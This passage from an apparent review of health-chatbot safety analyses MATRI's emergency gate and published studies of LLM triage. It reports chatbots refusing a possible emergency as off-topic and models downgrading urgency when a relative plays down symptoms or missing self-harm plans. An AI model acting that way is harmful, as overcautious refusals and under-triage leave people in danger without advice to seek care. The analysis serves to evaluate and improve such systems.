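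Other messages need two templates. A woman who writes "He kicked me in the stomach and now I'm bleeding heavily" needs a hospital first and a helpline afterwards, and the violence template alone could delay her treatment. Someone who has already taken an overdose needs an ambulance before a counsellor. A safer program would record the category of the matching rule, put the medical instruction first whenever the message mentions a physical danger, and add the helpline below. The violence template also needs careful wording, because a partner who shares the phone may read it.

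### Templates in the wrong language

In the tests on real questions, the templates existed only in English. A woman who wrote in Hindi about a haemorrhage could therefore get a reply in English, even though the chatbot could answer her questions about iron-rich foods in Hindi.

Jha and colleagues blame the English templates for replies matching the user's language less well after triage was added. On their scale from 1 (best) to 3, the average worsened from 1.24 to 1.31 with retrieval and from 1.24 to 1.83 without it. If the gate fired as rarely as it did in the final system, the templates can't fully explain the larger change, because about 230 of the 781 replies would have had to go from the best score to the worst, and the final system sent only 17 templates.

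Translating the templates is easier than most repairs in this field because clinicians only have to check a few short texts in three languages. Jha and colleagues planned to have the templates translated. The program still has to identify the user's language, which may be difficult when she types Hindi in Latin letters. Sending the template in both Hindi and English would avoid this problem.

### When an emergency gets a refusal

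Three maternal-health experts reviewed the 17 real messages that received a template.

| Reply | Experts' view of the message | Messages | Correct replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency template | Possible crisis | 4 | 4 |
| Refusal as out of scope | Routine | 11 | 10 |
| Refusal as out of scope | Possible crisis | 2 | 1 |

All four escalations were correct, which is a good result, but four is too few to show that the gate's alarms are reliable. A gate whose alarms were right only half the time would still get four in a row right one time in 16. Jha and colleagues also report "0 false negatives" for the emergency templates, but the experts didn't check the 764 messages that received ordinary answers for missed emergencies, so this review couldn't have found any there.

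One of the two wrong refusals was to a routine nutrition question, and the other was to the person with a vague pain. Jha and colleagues explain that their partners would rather refuse some valid questions than respond badly to high-risk symptoms. That policy is reasonable for the nutrition question, but it doesn't justify the other refusal, because someone with a possible emergency got no advice to seek care.

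The paper doesn't explain how this happened, but the order of the checks suggests a likely cause. In the published procedure, the gate cannot refuse a message. Refusals come from the later model, whose instructions include a fixed reply to off-topic messages: "I'm sorry, I can only help with pregnancy and maternal-health questions." Suppose a woman writes, "My father's face is drooping on one side", which can be a sign of a stroke.

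1. None of the printed rules covers stroke, and the stored descriptions that the gate compares with her message are chosen for maternal and newborn care. The gate may well let it through.
2. Retrieval searches maternal and newborn guidelines and probably finds nothing useful.
3. The later model has instructions to escalate emergencies and to refuse off-topic messages. A drooping face isn't on its list of emergency signs, and her father isn't pregnant, so it may refuse.
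4. The program finds no emergency label on the draft and sends the refusal.

A short message about pain that doesn't mention pregnancy could also be refused as off-topic. The risk is greater in a chatbot that checks the topic before it checks for emergencies, because it could refuse even "My father has chest pain", which MATRI's rules would catch. When a program runs both checks together, as ECHO does, a crisis match should override an off-topic match.

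Developers can also make the refusal safer by adding a sentence that tells anyone in severe pain or danger to seek emergency care. When a symptom is vague, asking a question is better than refusing. *CARE-Bench* treats a targeted question with brief safety advice as the right response when a patient hasn't given enough information. Models given a short instruction to be safe and action-oriented responded that way in only 33.5% of the cases that called for it, so clinicians may want to write these questions in advance too.

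### Matching the reply to the danger

A template's advantage is that it can give one clear instruction. *CARE-Bench* prints ChatGPT-5.5's reply to a user who felt dizzy and asked what to do. The reply began with advice to lie down and sip water, continued with a long list of reasons to call 911, and ended with the questions that should have come first. A dizzy person would struggle to find the next step. MATRI's same-day reply could cause similar confusion, because it puts an instruction to see a clinician today above a generated answer that may describe care at home.

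But one instruction can't suit everyone who mentions suicide. Krishnan and colleagues argue that the reply should depend on severity, with a different response for each of their psychiatrist's four levels.

| Level | What the person writes | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Concern about someone else, or a general mention of suicide | Make sources of help available |
| Ideation | Hopelessness, or a wish not to exist, without a plan | Talk with the person, make a safety plan and follow up |
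| Behaviour | Thoughts about a method, or access to one | Arrange a prompt evaluation and limit access to the method |
| Attempt | A recent or imminent attempt, or a goodbye | Get emergency help |

The tools that chatbots commonly use are poor at telling these four levels apart. OpenAI's moderation filter had an F1 of only 0.395 across them, and it placed 69 of the 123 "behaviour" posts and 21 of the 54 "ideation" posts in the most severe level.

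Even the filter's score of 0.860 for separating the upper two levels from the lower two is less impressive than it looks, because about 65% of the posts belonged to the upper two levels and a program that called every post high-risk would have scored 0.787. All the posts came from a suicide forum, so the score also doesn't measure whether the filter can tell a suicidal message from an ordinary one. The filter was also tested on 405 single sentences written by clinicians, which are closer in length to chat messages. Its score on the same two-way split fell to between 0.40 and 0.43 because it rated too many milder statements as severe.

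The best language model scored higher across the four levels, at 0.562, but that score doesn't justify letting it choose freely among four templates. The same psychiatrist wrote the definitions, the labels and the prompt, which probably favoured the prompted models. No method scored above 0.324 on ideation, and the best model placed 11% of posts at least two levels away from the psychiatrist's label.

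A cautious design would put the crisis line in every reply and use the grade only to decide how strongly to urge immediate help and whether to continue the conversation. Grading a post one level too high or too low would then do little harm. Grading takes about half a second per post, which is fast enough.

### What a false alarm costs

Jha and colleagues list anxiety, unnecessary visits and extra load on the health system as harms of false alarms. These harms are serious for their users, some of whom live far from a qualified provider or struggle to pay for the journey. Their policy is still to accept a false alarm rather than miss an emergency. They report that the team decided how to balance the two by discussing cases, because the balance was hard to quantify.

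In a suicide crisis, an excessive response can lead to an involuntary psychiatric evaluation or a call to the person's emergency contacts. Krishnan and colleagues warn that the person may also lose a place where they felt safe talking and become less willing to seek help again.

False alarms can also harm other patients by adding to crowding in emergency departments, which research cited in *CARE-Bench* links to delayed care and worse outcomes. The paper also cites evidence that clinicians override many automated alerts when too many are of little value. Patients who receive several needless warnings may start ignoring them too, though studies of clinicians can't establish that. The risk is greatest in a service with few real emergencies, where false alarms can easily outnumber correct ones.

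### Whether people follow the advice

The closest large study of an automated service suggests that many people don't immediately accept a referral to hospital. *Patient Navigation Behavior in a Symptom-Based Self-Triage Mobile App* (Accorsi, Moreira and colleagues, 2025) analysed the logs of 62,006 adults who used a private Brazilian hospital's app. Users picked a complaint and answered a few questions, and the app then either told them to go to an emergency department or put them in a queue for a video consultation. They started another round of questions after 66% of the emergency referrals, but after only 9% of the referrals to a video consultation.

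Those percentages count rounds of questions, although the paper describes them as shares of users. The 114,525 emergency referrals far outnumbered the users, and one person went through the questions 63 times. Most users had probably opened the app to get a virtual visit, and the referral was an obstacle to getting one. The logs don't record how many went to hospital.

Chatbot users can do the same thing by rewording a message. A woman who gets the emergency template for "heavy bleeding" might try again with "a bit of bleeding". MATRI's published procedure screens the new message without reference to the first, so the gate could let it through and the model that runs after the gate could reassure her. A program that recorded the first alarm could ask her what had changed before it answered.

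In *To what extent do callers follow the advice given*, Nakubulwa, Greenfield and colleagues (2022) linked calls to NHS 111, England's non-emergency medical helpline, with records from urgent-care services in London. Of 137,897 cases in which the helpline advised going to an emergency department, 42% of patients went there next, 22% went to an out-of-hours doctor or a walk-in or urgent-care centre, and 34% had no further recorded contact. Some of that last group may have seen their own doctor during the day, which the linked data didn't cover. The advice was also missing from two-thirds of all records. Nakubulwa and colleagues cite Australian studies in which about two-thirds of callers followed the same advice.

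Surveys give higher figures. In *Factors Influencing the Use of Online Symptom Checkers in the United Kingdom*, 87.5% of respondents reported following a symptom checker's recommendations always or most of the time. That figure covers every kind of recommendation, including advice to stay at home, which is easier to follow than advice to go to hospital. *Patient Perspectives on the Usefulness of an Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Symptom Checker* (Meyer, Giardina and colleagues, 2020) asked specifically about emergency advice, and 14 of the 26 people who had received it reported following it. Both surveys rely on what people remember or choose to report, and a review, *Digital healthcare interventions to support parents with acutely ill children at home*, describes a study in which every parent misremembered how many emergency visits they had made in six months.

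There is even less evidence for chatbots built on language models. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review from September 2026, found that studies of symptom advice relied mostly on what people intended to do. In the experiments it covers, people were less willing to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's. The telephone figures are therefore the best available guide, and an operator shouldn't assume that much more than half of the people who receive an emergency template will go to hospital.

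Some of the reasons are practical. In interviews for *Exploring Laypersons' Experiences With a Mobile Symptom Checker App*, users sometimes dismissed advice as unrealistic when it didn't fit their view of the problem. The study cites earlier work in which people rejected advice they couldn't act on, for example because services were closed. A template that explains the danger and names an open hospital might work better than a bare instruction, but an operator would have to test that.

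### Ending the conversation at a crisis

A chatbot that sends a template and stops may leave a distressed person feeling dismissed. Maw, Lupi and colleagues tested a chatbot that asks hospital patients about problems such as housing and food (*Iterative Multidisciplinary Development and Evaluation of a Patient-Facing Social Determinants of Health*, 2026). It was instructed to end the interview and alert the clinical team at any sign of an emergency. A social worker played the patient in 27 invented cases, and three clinicians rated the conversations.

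The clinicians judged the chatbot's response to safety concerns acceptable in 69% of their ratings, but in only five of the twelve ratings (42%) for the four urgent cases. Maw and colleagues attribute the low scores to the planned stop, because the raters expected the chatbot to ask more. The raters' comments suggest that the scores were also low because the chatbot failed to stop when a patient mentioned trouble breathing. The social worker commented on one abrupt ending, "I think the person would have felt abandoned." The team decided that the chatbot should explain what happens next before closing a conversation.

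These imagined patients were in a hospital with staff nearby. Someone at home has only the phone number in the template, and may not want to call it. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 people who had used an AI chatbot during a mental-health crisis. More than half had never tried a helpline. About a third had turned to the chatbot because they feared other people would judge them, and about a third because they couldn't reach a professional or a friend. The sample was small and mostly satisfied with AI, so it can't represent everyone in crisis. Ajmani and colleagues also cite evidence that helplines reduce immediate risk for people who call, but that showing the number in search results persuades few people to call.

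One recommendation is that the chatbot help the user prepare to contact another person. *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, a conceptual paper, argues that a scripted referral can feel like rejection and add to the distress, though it doesn't measure how often that leads to harm. Continuing the conversation is also risky, because the chatbot may give bad advice to someone at high risk. A middle course is to send the crisis line first and then ask questions written by clinicians, such as whether someone is with the user and whether the user would like help wording a message to a friend. The crisis message also has to appear for the right people. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* reports that ChatGPT Health's alerts sometimes failed to appear when users described specific plans for self-harm.

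An operator with enough staff can pass the conversation to a person. *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* describes PROMPTS, a free text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers. Its software answers about 86% of messages and sends the rest to trained agents, who are on duty day and night and reply to high-priority messages within a minute. An agent can ask a woman who reports bleeding how heavy it is, call off a false alarm, or find out why she hasn't left for hospital. A service without agents could at least send a follow-up message half an hour later to ask whether she has gone.

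## What happens to emergencies the gate misses

An emergency that the gate misses goes to retrieval and then to the later model, which may still recognise it. A common worry is that this model is slower than the gate and less likely to detect the urgency. Missed urgency matters more, because the delay is only a few seconds. If the later model does miss urgency more often, the reason could be that the gate leaves it the hardest cases, that its instructions favour giving information, or that the retrieved passages lead it to give routine advice, and each of these would need a different fix.

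### What MATRI's later model caught

MATRI's test results allow a rough check. In 450 test messages, the gate escalated 103 and the later model another 160. Together they caught 239 of 270 emergencies and raised 24 false alarms. The totals don't show which stage raised the false alarms, but they still put narrow limits on how well the later model did:

- If the later model raised all 24, every one of the gate's 103 escalations was a real emergency. The gate then left 167 emergencies, and the later model caught 136 of them, or 81%.
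- If the gate raised all 24, it found only 79 emergencies and left 191. The later model caught 160 of those, or 84%.

The gate's own sensitivity was therefore between 29% and 38%. In MATRI, the model after the gate was much better at recognising emergencies, even though it received only the ones the gate had missed. That model was GPT-4 Turbo, an old model that OpenAI announced in 2023.

These figures don't apply to every chatbot. MATRI's later model has to label each message's urgency before it answers, and its instructions list ten danger signs. A model instructed only to answer the question might catch fewer emergencies. The count also includes some immediate emergencies that the system marked as same-day.

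### The cases left over are harder

A later model can catch a smaller share of the emergencies the gate misses than of all emergencies, even if the model itself is no worse. Suppose 100 emergencies reach a chatbot, 60 explicit and 40 vague. If the later model would catch 98% of the explicit ones and 80% of the vague ones, it would catch about 91 of the 100 without the gate.

If a gate in front of the model catches 50 of the explicit emergencies, the model receives the other 10 and all 40 vague ones. It catches about 42 of these 50, or 84%. Its catch rate has fallen from 91% to 84% although the model hasn't changed, and the chatbot as a whole now catches 92 emergencies instead of 91. An operator who saw only the 84% might wrongly blame the gate.

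Something like this probably happens in MATRI. Jha and colleagues report that the whole system caught 43 of 45 immediate emergencies in its 150 English test messages, but only 35 of 45 same-day ones. Ten of the 12 emergencies that both stages missed were therefore same-day cases, which tend to be more ambiguous.

### How often newer models miss an emergency

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave 60 cases written by clinicians to ChatGPT Health, the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Each case came in 16 versions, which varied details such as the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative played the symptoms down. In each of its 960 responses, the tool had to pick one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to an emergency department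 now.

ChatGPT Health rated 52% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were. It told some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, or with impending respiratory failure to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It did recognise textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions. Mount Sinai reports that in one asthma case, it identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting.

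In borderline cases, the recommendation was also more likely to change when a friend or relative played down the symptoms. The odds of a change were 11.7 times as high (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), and most of the changes were towards less urgent care. For example, if 5% of recommendations would have changed anyway, an odds ratio of 11.7 would raise that to about 38%.

Written rules have an advantage here because they don't factor in a mother-in-law's opinion, although the "not" in "she says it's not serious" could still trigger MATRI's negation guard.

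ChatGPT Health also has a crisis message that directs suicidal users to a helpline. It appeared more often when users described no specific method than when they described one, although a specific method usually means more danger. An operator can't assume that a general-purpose product's own crisis message will catch what a gate misses.

OpenAI welcomed independent research but told Pulse Today, a British news site for doctors, that the study didn't reflect how people typically use the tool.

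### How much of the 52% comes from the test itself

The 52% is 33 of 64 responses, all from four of the 60 cases: two descriptions of an asthma attack and two of diabetic ketoacidosis. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found from the released data that asthma accounted for 28 of the 33, so ChatGPT Health rated asthma too low in 88% of responses and ketoacidosis in only 16%. The right answer for the asthma cases is also open to dispute. The patient could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler, and the physician who audited the answers for the reply didn't agree that this required an emergency department immediately.

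They objected mainly to the format of the original prompt, which forced ChatGPT Health to choose a letter from A to D, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. The team couldn't access ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they tested the format on other models.

In one experiment, researchers wrote their own asthma case and ran it 25 times per model in each of two formats. When the models had to pick a lettered option, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in 4 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. When they could answer in their own words, all three recommended emergency care every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it every time in both formats.

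An earlier version of the paper concluded from results like these that the format caused the failure, not the models' ability. The current version is more cautious because a second experiment gave evidence against that conclusion. In that experiment, the team gave the original cases to GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, two Claude models, and two Gemini models. The table shows the results for the four emergency cases.

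| Message | Answer | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Letter, with the original instructions | 17% |
| Original wording | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might write it | Letter | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient might write it | Free text | 50% |

In these cases, requiring the models to answer with a letter made them look safer. Every free-text answer scored as not urgent enough still recommended care within a day or two, and most answers to these cases were conditional. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones, to be seen that day, and to go to an emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check them. Two of the tested models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored the free-text answers by their main recommendation and ignored the conditions.

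Requiring models to answer with a letter therefore explains part of the failure for some models and cases, but allowing free text doesn't solve it. The 52% figure is a poor estimate of the share of emergencies ChatGPT Health misses in general, but it does show that a capable model can miss the same serious presentation repeatedly. A written rule can fix that kind of gap.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* covers many more emergencies.

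Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) wrote 112 psychiatric cases with the help of a language model, a quarter of them emergencies, and turned each into a message to a chatbot. They tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok-4. The models rated 23 of 415 emergencies too low, or 5.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%), but in all 23 they still advised an assessment within 48 hours. Their explanations often described a severe deterioration but gave a lack of active suicidal intent or violence as the reason for the lower rating.

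Of 786 wrong ratings, 763 were too urgent, and the models that missed the fewest emergencies tended to overrate urgency the most. The messages were also unusually informative. Half were longer than 560 words, and each was supposed to contain every fact needed for the decision. A WhatsApp message of a few words would give a model much less information.

Results varied by model and field in two smaller studies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) tested models on respiratory questions. Of the 50 high-risk responses from each model, 4 from ChatGPT-5.5, 8 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 from Grok 4.1 rated the urgency too low. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models chose the right level of care 89% of the time and generally recognised cases needing immediate emergency department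 care.

None of these studies tested the flagship models of late 2026, which may well do better, but newer models haven't always improved on this task. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared an older and a newer model in each of four families. The newer model's sensitivity to emergencies was 7.1 points higher for Claude Sonnet, 4.2 points higher for Grok, unchanged for GPT-5 and 3.6 points lower for Gemini Pro.

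### Instructions to inform

Most models after the gate are instructed to answer questions, so they might treat a frightening message as a request for information. The psychiatric study is somewhat reassuring, because its models didn't need to be told they were doing triage to recognize emergencies. Its main prompt defined the four levels of urgency and asked for a rating, and sensitivity to emergencies was 94.4%. A second prompt dropped the definitions and asked only for a sentence on what to do next, including when to get any medical assessment, and sensitivity was 96.2%.

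But even the second prompt included a question about the timing of care, so it doesn't show what a model does when a patient asks which tea would help the crushing feeling in her chest and the model has been instructed to answer the question.

*CARE-Bench* comes closer to ordinary use. Its developers built 500 cases from medical dialogues and patients' questions, and revealed the facts of each case in up to three stages. They ran 11 models on 269 of these stages, once with only the patient's words and once with a short added instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. GPT-5.5 classified the advice in each answer. The table shows how often each model failed to recommend urgent care in the 51 stages that called for it, including those that called for same-day care.

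| Model | Missed without the instruction | Missed with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15.7% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5.9% | 11.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.6% | 13.7% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 5.9% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.6% | 19.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 25.5% | 21.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.7% | 23.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 37.3% | 25.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 23.5% | 27.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 45.1% | 37.3% |
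| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 86.3% | 56.9% |

The instruction reduced the average miss rate only from 27% to 24%, and five of the 11 models missed more of the urgent cases with it than without it. Each case counts for two percentage points, so the smaller changes may be due to chance. A limit on answer length may also have cut off some advice, mostly in the runs without the instruction. Still, a general request to be safe isn't a reliable fix. Medical training doesn't guarantee good triage either, since HuatuoGPT-o1, a model built for healthcare, did worst.

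A more specific prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar that runs on an Android device. With the original prompt, its small model, Gemma 4 E4B, answered about a third of 312 Kenyan clinical questions with little more than advice to see a doctor. After Ren rewrote the prompt to require concrete treatment advice before any referral, that share fell to 3%, but the share of answers that an automated judge rated potentially harmful rose from 12.8% to 15.7%.

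The change makes sense for nurses, who are treating the patient. In a chatbot for patients, however, "see a doctor" is often the right answer, so a developer who copied this prompt to make the chatbot more helpful could remove some of the protection behind the gate. Measuring the risk directly would require running a later model like MATRI's on the same emergencies with and without its emergency instructions.

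### When the danger sign comes later

Many emergencies become apparent over several messages. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models update their judgement as a conversation goes on. The test used 425 nurse-patient triage conversations generated by language models, most or all from hospital records, and 50 written by clinicians.

 

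The six models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and two each from the Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 families. They rated urgency on the five-level scale that many emergency departments use. The team scored their agreement with the correct levels, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and about 0 meaning guessing. The score penalises large errors more than small ones.

The models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 when given a complete written record. They all scored lower when given the conversation instead, and giving them more of it did not significantly improve their scores. In another test on 50 of the conversations, each model could choose when to make its decision. The best model scored 0.295, GPT-5.5 scored 0.280 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.215. Three clinicians who did the same task waited longer before deciding and scored between 0.89 and 0.94, so the conversations contained the necessary information.

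The models seem to have based their ratings mainly on the patient's opening complaint. Deleting the first four turns changed the ratings at every later point in the conversation, while deleting turns from the middle hardly changed them. The models could list the warning signs in the later turns if asked, but didn't use them properly. In the four models whose internal probabilities the team could inspect, the correct level became less likely as the conversation went on. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't help the larger models.

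The models' ratings clustered around the second and third most urgent levels, so many of their errors exaggerated minor complaints, and the low agreement score doesn't measure how often they missed emergencies. The finding is still a good reason to run the gate on every message. If a woman starts with a mild headache and writes four messages later that she is seeing spots, the model after the gate may keep its initial assessment. MATRI's printed rule for "seeing spots" would match regardless of how the conversation began.

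*Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* summarises a randomised study by Bean and colleagues (2026) in which members of the public asked language models about medical scenarios. The models gave accurate advice when they received the scenarios directly, but much less accurate advice when people described the problem themselves. People left out details or misread the answers, and the models sometimes focused on a single term.

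### Whether retrieved passages hide the urgency

Retrieval could hide an emergency if the search finds passages about harmless forms of a symptom. A pregnant woman who mentions swollen feet and a bad headache might get passages about normal swelling in pregnancy.

Jha and colleagues also ran versions of MATRI without retrieval in their comparison on 781 real questions. The table shows the scores for flagging emergencies, from 1 (best) to 3 (worst).

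| Version | Without triage | With triage |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 1.20 | 1.14 |
| Retrieval | 1.22 | 1.12 |

Retrieval made flagging slightly worse without triage and slightly better with it. A difference of 0.02 would result if about 16 of the 781 answers moved by one point, so the effect on this measure is close to zero. But most of the questions were routine, so the average could hide a serious effect on the few emergencies.

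Which passages the chatbot retrieves may matter more than whether it retrieves at all. Jha and colleagues chose the model that re-orders MATRI's search results partly because it more often moved passages about danger signs to the top. They report that re-ordering improved the flagging score from 1.28 to 1.22.

That gain may be overstated. All five scores published for the version without re-ordering are identical to those of a version that translated questions into English before searching, so the two are probably the same run. A version that searched in the original language scored 1.24. If that is the fairer comparison, re-ordering improved the score by only 0.02.

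MAM-AI gives stronger evidence that retrieval can make answers worse, though it didn't measure urgency. Its answers contained 33% of the key facts on the experts' lists without retrieval and 28% with it. The share of harmful answers stayed at about 16%, so retrieval made the answers less complete but not clearly less safe. On a second set of questions, retrieval hurt larger models' answers more, so switching to a larger model wouldn't necessarily fix the problem.

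Ren also shows that a small change in wording can alter which passages are retrieved. A question about a pregnant woman with "severe nausea" retrieved a section on treatment, and the answer named specific drugs. The same question with the medical term, "hyperemesis gravidarum", retrieved a definition and a student exercise, and the answer was vague. An operator can't easily detect such failures from the search scores. In a test with a different small model, similarity scores were no better than chance at predicting whether retrieval would help or hurt an answer.

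In an emergency department in Hong Kong, by contrast, retrieval clearly helped. Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, gave DeepSeek-V3 nurses' notes on 236 patients. Their system looked up the relevant sections of the local triage guideline and similar cases among 3,000 other patients. It chose the correct triage level out of five in 80% of cases, up from 54% without retrieval.

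Most of the improvement came from rating fewer patients as more urgent than they were. When the team grouped the levels into immediate, urgent and non-urgent, the share of patients rated too high fell from 28.8% without retrieval to 12.7% with it. The number rated too low barely changed, from four to three. Without retrieval, the model recognised all 46 immediate patients but sent four urgent ones to the non-urgent queue, where the typical wait is about four hours. With retrieval, it sent no urgent patients to that queue but placed three of the 46 immediate patients in the urgent group, where the typical wait is about half an hour. These differences involve so few patients that they could easily be due to chance.

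The contrast with MATRI and MAM-AI probably comes from what the systems retrieved. The passages retrieved in Hong Kong described how urgent similar complaints are, while guidelines on pregnancy mostly explain conditions and their treatment. The nurses' notes also included vital signs, which a patient at home usually can't supply. The Hong Kong system took about a minute per case, which is slow for a chat.

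### Safeguards after the gate

The safeguard with the most direct evidence is a second check by the later model. In MATRI, this check caught more than four-fifths of the emergencies that reached it. The model writes its label before its answer, so it isn't checking a draft. The second experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues gives some support to requiring a label. Across all 60 cases, the models chose an acceptable level 84.4% of the time when they had to answer a patient-style message with a letter and 78.7% when they answered in free text. But in the asthma test, requiring a letter made three models miss an emergency that they identified in free text. Developers therefore need to test the label with the model their chatbot will use.

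A separate check that reads both the message and the finished draft could catch a different error. It might have flagged ChatGPT Health's asthma answer, which described respiratory failure and then advised waiting. None of these studies tested such a check on emergencies that a gate had missed. The check would also have to distinguish direct warnings from conditional ones, because about 60% of the free-text answers that Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected included advice to seek more urgent care only if some further fact was true. If it escalated every draft that mentioned a hospital, it would raise too many false alarms to be useful.

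Using a different language model for this check may help less than developers hope. Srirag and colleagues found that their six models agreed with one another more than with the correct answer, so a second model may well miss the same emergency. An estimate that treats the two models' errors as independent would be too optimistic.

As another safeguard, a developer could add a short list of danger signs for the woman's stage of pregnancy to every prompt, so that the later model has them even when the search fails. MATRI's instructions already contain such a list, but nobody has published MATRI's results without it. The closest test of retrieving danger signs is MATRI's re-ordering of passages, which produced a small and uncertain gain.

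Adding danger signs to the passages could also cause unnecessary escalations. MATRI's later model has to escalate if emergency signals appear "in the query or retrieved evidence". If every set of passages included a list of danger signs, a model that followed this instruction literally would escalate every message. The instruction should refer to signs the woman reports, and the passages should only help the model recognise them.

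Models rarely ask follow-up questions when a vague message calls for them. In *CARE-Bench*, the models stopped to ask for missing information in only 19% of the cases that called for it, and the short safety instruction raised this to 33.5%. The models that Srirag and colleagues tested also made poor use of what patients said later. A chatbot could work around this by writing a new summary of the facts after each reply and judging that summary from scratch. The models scored higher on complete records, which suggests that this would help, but Srirag and colleagues didn't test this fix. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call for tests with scripted patient replies, which would show whether asking questions leads to better decisions.

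Developers can also tell the later model that a pass from the gate doesn't rule out an emergency, though there seems to be no published test of this instruction. It is worth considering because ChatGPT Health's advice became less urgent when a relative played down the symptoms, and a note that the message "passed screening" might have the same effect. The simplest precaution is to leave the gate's result out of the prompt, as MATRI's published prompt outline does.

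Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran a preliminary test of a fuller triage instruction, which told models to reason like a frontline clinician and to consider separately how serious a condition might be and how soon the patient must be seen. With this instruction, GPT-5.3 Instant chose an acceptable urgency level in 90% of the 60 cases and GPT-5.4 in 88%, the highest scores in the paper. This was a single run, and the scores cover all urgency levels, so they don't show how many more emergencies the models caught. Two Claude models did slightly worse when they also had extended time to reason, mainly because they raised more false alarms.

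## How accurate the gate must be and how to measure it

Jha and colleagues say MATRI's gate only has to catch the clear cases and need not be perfectly accurate. That is reasonable if the later model catches most of the emergencies the gate misses. But nothing after the gate can correct a false alarm, so their argument is a better reason to tolerate missed emergencies than false alarms.

### Which mistakes a later step can correct

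In MATRI, the gate's "emergency now" decisions are final, while its passes are only provisional.

A well-known program for finding faces in photographs works the other way round. Viola and Jones's *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* describes how it divides an image into thousands of small windows and puts each one through up to 38 checks, starting with those that need the least computation. The program discards a window for good if it fails any check and counts it as a face only if it passes all of them.

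A later check cannot recover a face that an earlier one has discarded, so every check has to let nearly all faces through. Viola and Jones give the example of ten checks that each keep 99% of the faces reaching them, which together keep about 90% (0.99¹⁰). Each check can make many more mistakes on image windows without a face. If each wrongly keeps 30% of the ones that reach it, only about six in a million pass all ten.

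| Design | Mistakes that a later step can correct | Mistakes that are final |
|---|---|---|
| Face detector | False alarms | Missed faces |
| MATRI's gate | Missed emergencies | False alarms |
| Gate with no later check | None | Both |
| Gate whose alarms go to staff, with a later check on passes | Both | None |

A gate like MATRI's should therefore fire only when it is fairly sure, even though a missed emergency is the worse mistake. Jha and colleagues seem to have conflicting aims, because they designed the written rules for precision, but their policy is to accept a false alarm rather than miss an emergency. These aims are compatible if the policy applies to the whole chatbot, with the gate catching the clear cases and the later model escalating the doubtful ones. If the later model never escalates anything, the gate must miss almost nothing, like the face detector.

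### How much the gate adds to sensitivity

Call the gate's sensitivity *g*, and call the share of the gate's misses that the later model catches *m*. The chatbot's overall sensitivity is then:

S = g + (1 − g) × m

Suppose the gate catches 80 of every 100 emergencies, and the later model would catch 90 if it saw them all. How many the two catch together depends on which 10 the model would miss.

| What happens to the gate's 20 misses | Later model catches | Overall sensitivity |
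|---|---|---|
| The two stages' mistakes are independent | 18 (90%) | 0.98 |
| The model catches everything the gate catches, and half of the rest | 10 (50%) | 0.90 |
| As above, but passing the gate makes the model less alert | 6 (30%) | 0.86 |

In the second row, the gate adds nothing, because the model alone would also have caught 90 emergencies. In the third, the chatbot would be safer without the gate. This can happen only if the model behaves differently once a message has passed the gate, for example because the prompt states that the message has already passed a safety check. Otherwise, the model misses ten emergencies in total, so it can miss at most ten of the 20 that the gate missed, and the overall sensitivity can't fall below 0.90.

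*Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* (Pokharel, White and colleagues, 2022) applies the independent version of this formula to COVID-19. It assumes that a rapid test catches 70% of infections and a laboratory test catches 90%. If everyone with a negative rapid test then took the laboratory test, the two tests together would catch 97% of infections. The paper points out that the order of the tests doesn't affect their combined accuracy. For a chatbot, this means putting the gate first saves time but catches no more emergencies than running the same check alongside the model.

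Assuming that two tests miss cases independently usually overstates their combined sensitivity. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, examined patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test caught nine of ten cancers. If the second had been independent, the pair would have had a sensitivity of 0.99. But the second test missed the same cancer as the first, so the pair's sensitivity was 0.90. Ten cancers are too few for a firm estimate, and repeating one test is an extreme case, but some overlap in misses is to be expected because a cancer that bleeds little is hard for both tests to detect, just as a vague message is hard for both a gate and a model.

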